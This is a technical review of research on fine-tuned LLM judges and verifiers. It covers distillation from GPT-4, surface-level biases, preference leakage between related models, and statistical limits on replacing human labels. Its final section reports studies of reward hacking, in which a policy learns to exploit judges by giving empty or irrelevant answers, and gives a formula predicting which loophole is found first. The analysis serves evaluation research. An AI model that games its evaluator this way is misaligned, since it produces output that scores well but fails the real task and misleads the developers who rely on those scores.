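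Zeng and colleagues made most of the misleading pairs by setting a plain answer to the instruction against a stronger model's answer to a similar instruction. They found the similar instruction in the same dataset or had GPT-4 write it. For the rest, they had GPT-4 write a polished but unhelpful answer, or they constructed the pair by hand. Huang and colleagues ran the 2023 judges on all five sets, this time using the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus.

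| Kind of pair | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 59% | 70% | 53% | 94% |
| Similar instruction, from dataset | 23% | 17% | 21% | 22% | 64% |
| Similar instruction, by GPT-4 | 26% | 22% | 22% | 17% | 77% |
| Unhelpful answer, by GPT-4 | 47% | 43% | 47% | 28% | 77% |
| Made by hand | 28% | 26% | 24% | 33% | 75% |

Every fine-tuned judge scored below the 50% that guessing would give on all four misleading sets. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of a severe bias toward surface qualities such as formality and length.

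The comparison with guessing is partly unfair. Zeng and colleagues collected eight ChatGPT verdicts on each candidate pair and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. A judge that makes the same mistakes as ChatGPT therefore scores below 50%. Llama 2 Chat and Falcon, general models not specially trained as judges, also did worse than chance. Auto-J and Prometheus were built from smaller Llama 2 Chat models, so they may have had this weakness before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues didn't test those starting models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made it worse.

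Distillation didn't pass on GPT-4's resistance to polished wrong answers. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, but it still judged fewer than half the examples in each misleading test set correctly. This is probably because the better answer in ordinary training data is usually also the more polished one, so a student model can match most of GPT-4's verdicts without learning how GPT-4 chooses between a polished wrong answer and a plainer correct one.

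### What fine-tuning does to the model

Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on each judge's data. DeBERTa outputs a label or a number, not text, and is about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge. It matched 81.3% of the labels on JudgeLM's test, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%, and 72.3% on PandaLM's, compared with PandaLM's 69.0%. On Prometheus's test, its correlation was 0.84, compared with Prometheus's 0.86. It did much worse only on Auto-J's test, with 31.7% compared with Auto-J's 53.6%, possibly because it could read at most 512 tokens and many of the examples were longer.

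They then trained two versions of Vicuna, JudgeLM's starting model. One wrote its verdict as text and the other produced it through a new classification layer. The two did about equally well. On Prometheus's test, the scores from both versions and from DeBERTa correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's scores.

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. Every training example uses the same template and asks for the same kind of output, so training rewards whatever predicts the label in that data and does nothing to preserve the ability to follow other instructions. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both still answered in their usual format. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to look specifically for invented facts or toxic language hardly changed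 their accuracy.

In the same study, though, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on pairs that test safety from 72% to 87%, so it could still make some use of a new instruction. The DeBERTa comparison shows that a model without general skill can pass the tests, but a larger model that passes them may still have that skill. The judges' failures on other formats are stronger evidence that they lack general skill.

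### Sending doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues don't recommend abandoning fine-tuned judges. They propose letting the small judge decide the cases it is confident about and passing the others to GPT-4. To measure doubt, they compute

*D* = *H*(judge) − *H*(starting model)

where *H* is the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the verdict text. Subtracting the starting model's entropy is meant to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge.

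When GPT-4 judged the half of the cases that JudgeLM was least confident about, average accuracy on four tests rose from JudgeLM's 69.7% to 77.5%. The same method raised Auto-J's average from 69.1% to 77.2%. GPT-4 alone reached 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74%, so choosing the cases by confidence added roughly three points. The four tests don't include LLMBar, though, and a judge that mistakes polish for quality may be confident when it is wrong. The method would then not send those cases to GPT-4.

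### Tests of newer judges

Newer judges do much better on misleading pairs. *VERA* (2026) reports averages of 65.0% and 70.2% on LLMBar's four misleading sets for judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 2023 judges averaged between 25% and 31%. Some of the improvement probably comes from better starting models, and some from the filter, since a recent model is less likely to make the mistakes ChatGPT made in 2023.

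*JudgeBench* (2024) supports Huang and colleagues less than it first seems to. Every fine-tuned judge it tested except Skywork's scored below 50% at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a judge that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. Technical limits also hurt the older judges. PandaLM and JudgeLM could take in only 2,048 tokens, so *JudgeBench* had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

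The fine-tuned judges scored higher than the models they were trained from. The smaller Prometheus 2 scored 35%, compared with about 7% for its Mistral starting model, which nearly always chose the first answer with one prompt and nearly always declared a tie with another. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53%, compared with 41% for its Llama starting model. Training therefore improved these judges on questions unlike their training data, though it didn't make them as good as the best general models.

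Broader training data seems to help a judge handle different formats. *Atla Selene Mini* was trained on single scores, pairwise comparisons and yes-or-no questions. In its developers' tests, it beat its starting model on ten of eleven benchmarks outside its training data. On the other, which covers long answers to questions, it scored 0.69 against the starting model's 0.73. It also kept its lead on RewardBench when the prompt's format changed. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that its judges did better than general Qwen models on some tests of ordinary ability, so training a model as a judge need not destroy its other skills.

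Independent tests are less favorable. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 judges against programmers' choices between two code completions, edits or chat replies. Fine-tuned judges didn't reliably beat general ones. Selene Mini matched the programmer's choice on only 19% of the chat pairs when it had to do so whichever reply came first, and the figures imply that its own verdict stayed the same in both orders on only about 30%. By the same measure, the largest Skywork judge matched 52% of the chat pairs and its starting model 28%, but the two were almost level on completions and edits. This suggests that the same training can help a lot on one kind of task and hardly at all on a similar one.

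Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that Prometheus 2 gave unexpected results with any prompt except its developers' own, even though it was designed for custom criteria. *JudgePanel* (2026) finds that specialized judges don't consistently outperform general models and that most have a position bias.

A new use can expose weaknesses that a standard benchmark misses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had ten trained judges pick the best of ten answers from the same model. They measured

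*h* = (*p*(judge) − *p*(default)) / (*p*(perfect) − *p*(default))

where *p*(judge) is the performance of the chosen answers, *p*(default) that of the model's single default answer, and *p*(perfect) that of the best possible choices. Skywork's judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters are only 4 points apart on RewardBench, but the small one achieved 4% of the possible gain and the large one 18%. The two versions of Prometheus 2 chose better than chance but worse than always taking the default answer. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often use style to choose correctly. Answers from one model look much more alike.

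The judges could also assess unfinished solutions to some extent, although none had been trained to do so. All ten beat random choice when they guided a step-by-step search, but none matched the best process reward model. The judges' written critiques didn't help models improve their answers.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges on new responses, some to questions from their training data and others to new questions of a familiar type. Nearly all did worse on the new questions. Supervised fine-tuning led to the smallest drops in most cases, so imitation doesn't seem to be the training method that most limits a judge to questions it has seen.

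### Biases that a teacher could pass on

A distilled judge could also learn its teacher's biases. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge distilled from one teacher inherits the teacher's preferences for longer answers, for answers listed in certain positions and for the teacher's own answers. This is plausible because training rewards the student for copying biased verdicts as much as sound ones, but the warning is not experimental evidence.

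The strongest bias in many current teachers may be a preference for formatted text. *Judging the Judges* compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people averaged 57%. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral, so the choice of teacher probably matters.

### Preference leakage

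A model's preferences can also spread through the answers it writes for other models to train on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when a judge grades a model that trained on answers from the judge itself or from a related model. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness between the judge and the model that generated the training answers:

- They are the same model.
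- One descends from the other, through further training or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues take two judges, *i* and *j*, and train one student on each judge's answers. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives student *i*, the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ [(WR(*i*, *i*) − *A*ᵢ)/*A*ᵢ + (WR(*j*, *j*) − *A*ⱼ)/*A*ⱼ]

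where *A*ᵢ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student *i*, and *A*ⱼ the same for student *j*. Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each average is 50%, each judge's figure for its own student is a fifth above it, and the score is 20%.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B with no earlier instruction training were then trained separately on each model's answers. These student models answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the same three models that had produced the training answers judged the students' answers.

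| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that a judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the rival judge gives the same student about 38%. That gap is more than enough to reverse a close ranking.

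Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers, or Gemini may be the only one of the three that favors its own student. The score can't distinguish these cases because it compares judges only with each other. A separate test against human verdicts suggests a bias in GPT-4. It wrongly preferred answers from related models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answers.

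With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score depended on how closely the generator was related to the judge:

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second case, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral model, and most of the effect remained after this extra step. The score also rose with the share of related data in the training set, with no safe threshold.

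The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers when asked. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so training had left a recognizable style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when a generator only chose between existing answers and the student trained on those choices with direct preference optimization.

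*Who Judges Matters* (2026) also supports a family effect. Every model family it tested got extra support from its own family's judge. With other factors controlled for, the probability the judge assigned to the text accounted for 61% of this effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, found no such bias. A Claude judge's scores for two students didn't consistently rise relative to a GPT judge's as the students trained on more examples from Claude. But even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples from Claude, so the study could have missed a bias already present at that point.

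### A judge and a model with the same teacher

A small judge distilled from GPT-4o's verdicts would probably favor a chatbot trained on GPT-4o's answers. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues tested generators that descended from a judge but not the reverse.

There are two reasons to expect a judge trained on GPT-4o's verdicts to favor answers in GPT-4o's style. First, if GPT-4o favors its own style, its verdicts contain that preference, and the judge learns to reproduce them. Second, if the judge also learns to write GPT-4o's explanations, it assigns higher probability to text in that style, and *Who Judges Matters* links higher probability to more support. The judge's training data may reinforce both effects. JudgeLM, for example, learned from GPT-4's verdicts on answers that included some from Alpaca and Vicuna, which Li and colleagues count as GPT-4's relatives.

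The effect could also be weaker than in the teacher. A small judge doesn't copy every preference, and a developer can remove some of them by keeping only verdicts that agree with people's, as Auto-J's developers did. Researchers could measure the effect by distilling two judges from different teachers on the same set of answers and having each grade students of both teachers. Comparing the distilled judges' leakage score with the teachers' score would show how much of the bias survived distillation, and human verdicts would show which judge was biased. Until someone does this, a developer who distills a judge would be wise to choose a teacher unrelated to the models the judge will grade.

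### Evaluators trained on environment feedback

A verifier that reads an agent's trajectory and answers only YES or NO is a task-specific classifier by design. It doesn't need to apply a new rubric or judge a reply's tone, but it must work on repositories, agents and applications that weren't in its training data. The evidence that such verifiers do this is patchy.

The most encouraging result for new repositories comes from SWE-Gym, whose verifier improved results on SWE-bench Verified even though it had trained on different projects. Both collections contain only Python, so the result may not hold for other languages. A verifier can also fail on new issues from the same collection it trained on. On one of its three sources, SWE-Critix's verifier did worse than always giving the same answer.

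A verifier can also work less well when it scores an agent whose attempts weren't in its training data. SWE-Gym's verifier worked better when its training data included attempts by the agent it was scoring. It later failed to improve Qwen3-Coder's results, though the verifier's short input limit probably explains much of that failure.

Across applications, the results depend on how much the new task differs from the old one. The small judge in *VeriCUA*, which was trained on desktop tasks, did much better on mobile tasks than on web tasks. It beat a prompted GPT-5.4 on both, whereas most of the 2023 judges failed to beat GPT-4 on tasks unlike those they were trained on. None of these studies changes only the repository, only the agent or only the application. None compares matching evaluators trained on a teacher's verdicts and on test results for the same attempts, so they can't show which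 kind of label transfers better.

A developer may not notice when a verifier stops being useful on a new task. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) used Gemini models to score a smaller model's answers to questions about images, then trained the smaller model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, accuracy on new questions rose from 65% to 73%. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, the same method raised accuracy on the training questions by 3.5 points on average but lowered it on new ones by 1.4 points.

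Training the model to prefer answers known to be correct raised its accuracy on new MMMU questions by only 0.8 points, so little of what it learned would have carried over even with a perfect verifier. The verifier's errors turned that gain into a loss, but keeping only the pairs in which the verifier was highly confident in the preferred answer produced a gain of 1.0 point. Although Lin's verifiers were prompted rather than trained on outcomes, a trained verifier could fail in the same way. A developer would need new questions with known answers to find out.

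## Can an evaluator judge a model stronger than its teacher?

A developer who distills a judge from GPT-4o may soon need it to grade models that are stronger than GPT-4o. One argument holds that such a judge will misjudge work beyond its teacher's ability, however much data it trains on. The argument assumes that the judge learns to reproduce its teacher's verdicts, that a teacher can't reliably judge work it couldn't have done itself, and that nothing else in the training data corrects the teacher's mistakes.

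Each of these premises has exceptions. A student tends to copy its teacher's consistent mistakes but not its random ones. A developer can also correct for the teacher's mistakes by discarding verdicts that conflict with a known result. Such a filter helped the small judge in *VeriCUA* outperform its teacher. The premise about the teacher's ability is the most disputed, because checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it.

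### When checking is easier than producing

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives Sudoku and crosswords as examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute, so a weak player can check a much stronger player's solution.

Other tasks are harder to check. Showing that a program is correct means ruling out a failure on every possible input, which can be harder than writing the program, although one failing input is enough to show that it is wrong. A proof may contain one false step among a hundred true ones, and a judge may need nearly as much skill to notice it as the author would have needed to avoid it.

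*Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models each verify answers from 15 models, to test how far the difference between checking an answer and producing one helps. In nearly all pairings, the verifiers usually recognized correct answers, and they did so even more often when stronger models wrote them. But they caught far fewer of the stronger models' wrong answers. Weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model's mistakes are subtler and probably fall mostly on hard questions. A verifier can therefore seem to keep up with stronger models while accepting almost everything they write.

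### Judges trained on older models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* measured how a trained judge performs as the models it grades improve. The researchers used 40,000 olympiad-style math problems with known answers and divided nine open models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group of mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each example paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't choose by recognizing a better model's style.

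GPT-4o, the teacher, judged each pair several times, and the researchers checked its judgments against the known answer. They then trained judges from three open models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the right judgments, direct preference optimization on pairs of right and wrong judgments, and both at once. As in *JudgeBench*, a verdict counted as correct only if it was right with the two responses in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

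The table shows the results of the combined method on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Starting model | Trained on weak models, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

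Across all three methods, judges trained on weak models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. The average drop was 3.6 points, but the same models already scored 3.5 points lower on strong models' answers before any training as judges. So the drop seems to come mainly from strong models' answers being harder to judge, not from the training on weak ones.

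However, training can overcome that difficulty. In all nine comparisons, judges trained on strong models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than judges trained on weak models' answers. They lost little on the weak models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer who retrains a judge for new models can therefore usually stop using the old one.

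Unfamiliar questions lowered the judges' scores by about five points on average, slightly more than stronger models' answers did. One judge's score fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the drop on strong models' answers was at most 1.8 points, so how long a judge remains useful also depends on the subject.

The researchers also took judges trained on weak models' answers and updated them with a shorter round of training on strong models' answers. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their raw scores suggest otherwise. On strong models' answers, the update raised the three judges' accuracy by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. Letting the judges change more during the update helped one and left the other two worse than before.

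This study doesn't directly test whether an evaluator can judge a model stronger than its teacher, because it doesn't establish that any of the graded models was stronger than GPT-4o. But the way it built its training data suggests where a limit would appear. The researchers kept a pair only if GPT-4o had judged it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. This filter kept wrong verdicts from being treated as correct, but it also removed every pair that GPT-4o always got wrong. A developer who filters a teacher's verdicts this way gets reliable labels, but no examples of judgments the teacher can't make.

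### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers often want a judge to estimate how accurate a new model is. The simplest estimate is the share of answers that the judge accepts, but this is biased unless the judge accepts exactly as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. The bias can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose that every question has two options, and that several models correctly answer every question the judge would get right, plus some that it would get wrong. On the questions it would get wrong, the judge accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

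A small set of human labels can remove the bias. The developer has the judge score many answers, has people label a random few of them, and computes

estimate = (average judge score) + (average of true score minus judge score on the human-labeled answers)

This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts so that a useless judge doesn't make the estimate worse. The judge's benefit depends on how many human labels it saves.

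Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the answer is at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each of the judge's verdicts.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased and can use only the labels and verdicts, without outside knowledge of the judge or the questions.
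- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last condition compares judging with answering, so it describes the strongest models only on tasks where the two are about equally hard.

#### How the saving depends on correlation

Let *b* be the model's true accuracy, *p* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *q* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share *m* = *bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) of all answers. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is

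ρ² = *b*(1 − *b*)(*p* + *q* − 1)² / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

With *n* human labels and *N* further answers that only the judge has scored, the best unbiased estimate is as precise as one from

*n* / [1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*)]

human labels alone. As *N* grows, the gain levels off at a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). After that, more verdicts from the judge don't help, because the developer still has to measure the judge's bias from the human labels.

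Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The table shows how useful it is for three models, assuming unlimited verdicts.

| Model's true accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Share the judge accepts | ρ² | Human labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 0.49 | 505 |
| 90% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 0.31 | 687 |
| 98% | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.10 | 905 |

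The theorem covers the last two rows. Further down the table, the judge agrees with the truth more often but saves less labeling, so a high agreement rate is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. These figures assume that the judge catches the same share of every model's mistakes. If it catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, as *Variation in Verification* found, the saving shrinks faster.

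#### Why the limit is two

Dorner and colleagues prove the limit by finding the largest possible correlation algebraically, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The wrong answers the judge accepts count as errors for both the judge and the model. The judge's only other errors are the right answers it rejects, and the model's only other errors are the wrong answers the judge rejects. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, it must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half of its rejections are correct. In the second row of the table, for example, the judge rejects 170 of every 1,000 answers, and 90 of those are right.

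If a share *r* of a group of answers is wrong, the variance of the true score is *r*(1 − *r*), which is at least *r*/2 when *r* is no more than one half. At most half the answers the judge rejects are wrong, as just shown. The same is true of those it accepts, because otherwise the judge would be wrong more than half the time. Averaged over both groups, the variance that remains once the verdict is known is therefore at least half the model's error rate, or (1 − *b*)/2. The variance without the judge is *b*(1 − *b*), so at least 1/(2*b*) of it remains, and the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 2*b*. That is never more than two, and for a model that is right 90% of the time it is 1.8.

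#### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of only its verdict increased the factor slightly. They note that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

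The multiple-choice experiments were unfavorable to judges because the judge had to answer each question itself, and its answer replaced the key. This made checking an answer as hard as producing one. The limit is higher when checking is easier. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with a fifth of the model's errors could in principle make each human label worth up to ten. The researchers also expect larger savings where there is plenty of data to train a specialized evaluator.

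The theorem limits estimates of a model's accuracy, not every use of a judge. Suppose the judge from the table has to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If its errors on the two are independent and it picks at random when it accepts or rejects both, it will choose correctly 85% of the time. That could make it very useful for best-of-N, even though it saves less than a third of the human labels when estimating the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time.

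### When the judge's error rates are known

A developer who already knew the judge's error rates could correct its score without any new human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, which medical researchers developed for imperfect diagnostic tests:

*b* = (*m* + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

In the second row of the table, this gives (0.83 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.9, the model's true accuracy.

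Known error rates also remove the limit of two. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that *n* human labels combined with *N* verdicts are then worth *n* + ρ²*N* human labels, a total that keeps growing with the number of verdicts. With ρ² = 0.31 and ten additional verdicts per human label, each human label is worth about four. If the error rates are unknown, it is worth 1.4.

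In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates, and the limit applies again if those estimates come from the same human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the diagnostic-test correction is then less precise than prediction-powered inference when both use large samples. They also found that PPI++ with the best weighting is as precise as any method can be in this setting.

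Reusing a judge's error rates from an older model can bias the estimate of a new model's accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, but rejects 80% of the older model's wrong answers and only 50% of the new model's. If the new model is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 86% of its answers. Correcting for the older model's error rates gives an estimate of 94%, which is too high, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal the error.

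Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, where *p* + *q* − 1 was only 0.09, than for Qwen. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small mismatch in the error rates becomes a large error in the estimate. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

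The problem was milder on the math questions, where the judge's error rates for the two models didn't clearly differ. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on any shared correction, but this requires much of the labeling that the shared correction was meant to avoid.

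Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the human labels to work out a plausible range for each error rate, then finds the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the data within those ranges. The ranges prevent implausible error-rate estimates when there are few human labels, but they introduce a small bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treated all answers alike. Allowing the error rates to vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Since this error is roughly proportional to one over the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more human labels, which is helpful but far from enough to replace human labelers.

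### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several imperfect evaluators is another way to get past a single teacher's limits. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) does this with 33 open reward models and prompted judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters. Its method, Weaver, turns each verifier's score into a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers, and weights the rest by accuracy.

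It estimates those accuracies mostly without labels, from how often the verifiers agree with each other. In a simplified case, suppose that half of all answers are right, and that three verifiers are each better than chance, equally accurate on right and wrong answers and independent in their mistakes. If their accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the rate at which the first two agree satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

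and the other pairs follow the same rule. Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first verifier is right 90% of the time. The other two come out at 80% and 60%.

The weights then follow from Bayes' rule. If the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that the answer is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The best verifier's verdict outweighs the other two, whereas a simple majority vote would reject the answer. Weaver also allows for different error rates on right and wrong answers, and uses labels for about 1% of the data to estimate the share of right answers.

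The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks and used Weaver to choose one.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one answer | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 81.0% | 91.9% |

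On average, Weaver achieved over four-fifths of the gain that a perfect verifier would have made, while a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models achieved almost none. The combined system matched o3-mini, a stronger model, but had to write and check 100 answers to do so. The verifiers judged Llama's answers, not o3-mini's, so this doesn't show that weak verifiers can grade a stronger model.

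The assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes is also doubtful, since even frontier judges make many of the same ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. If most of the verifiers accept the same mistake, their agreement makes them look accurate. Weaver also did poorly on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the 100 answers were right. The researchers tried fitting it separately to easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by the share of right answers to each, which a developer wouldn't know for new questions.

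Running dozens of large verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers distilled Weaver into a model with 400 million parameters. It reads a question and an answer and predicts the probability that Weaver would assign. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%, or by about 97% when writing the answers is included. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested it on the rest, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on other kinds of question. The model nearly matched Weaver despite being far smaller than any of the verifiers Weaver combines, so how good a distilled evaluator can be depends more on the quality of its labels than on its size, at least on familiar questions.

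### Where a check exists

The main advantage of environment feedback here is that an answer key is just as accurate when the model being judged is stronger. This fits Silver and Sutton's case for learning from consequences. Training on this feedback doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will stay accurate as models improve, though. In the *Shelf Life* study, known answers kept wrong verdicts out of the training data, but the judges still did worse on stronger models' answers. The answer key also provided correct labels for those answers, and retraining on them more than made up the average loss.

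Such checks become scarcer as the work gets harder. An unsolved problem has no answer key, although software can check some solutions, such as proofs in a formal language like Lean. Tests for a large program cover only part of what it should do. A legal opinion or a research plan may have no check that gives a result soon enough to be useful.

In those areas, a developer can update an evaluator only with verdicts from experts or from a better teacher. A small company can usually wait for a better teacher, since stronger models appear every few months. A laboratory that has just trained the strongest model in the world has no stronger teacher, so it has to rely on experts, on combinations of weaker judges, or on checking an answer being easier than producing one.

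## Which evaluators hold up when a model is trained against them

An evaluator can do very well on a benchmark and still be a poor reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of outputs, mostly honest attempts at a task, so it contains few of the outputs that the evaluator overrates and that training pushes a policy toward.

### How a policy finds an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a math verifier accepts a meaningless phrase as a correct answer 60% of the time. If the policy writes that phrase once in every 1,000 answers, the flaw lowers the verifier's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. But each time the phrase earns a reward, training makes the policy more likely to write it again, and the phrase may eventually replace real answers.

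Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. For each pattern that a judge might wrongly accept, they compute

exposure = *N* × *p* × *FPR*

where *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the share of the policy's answers that fit the pattern, and *FPR* is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, the phrase above has an exposure of about 0.15. In their main experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

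Researchers trained a small Qwen model on math problems against seven judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. They tested whether the model would learn to exploit a judge by giving any of 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer. The original model almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that included some. In 12 of the 33 runs that began this way, the model learned to exploit its judge. The first kind of answer it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, and in 6 of them it was also the one the judge accepted most often. When a rule blocked one kind, the model exploited another.

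The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether they would hold up in training. One small verifier, fine-tuned for this task, was 97.9% accurate on these answers, compared with 93.3% for its starting model. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the starting model in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted each of two empty answers on more than 60% of problems, while the starting model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

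An evaluator is most open to exploitation on problems that the policy can't yet solve. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. This is partly because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If an empty answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, it gets an advantage of about 2.6. If the judge also accepts six honest answers, the empty one gets only about 0.4.

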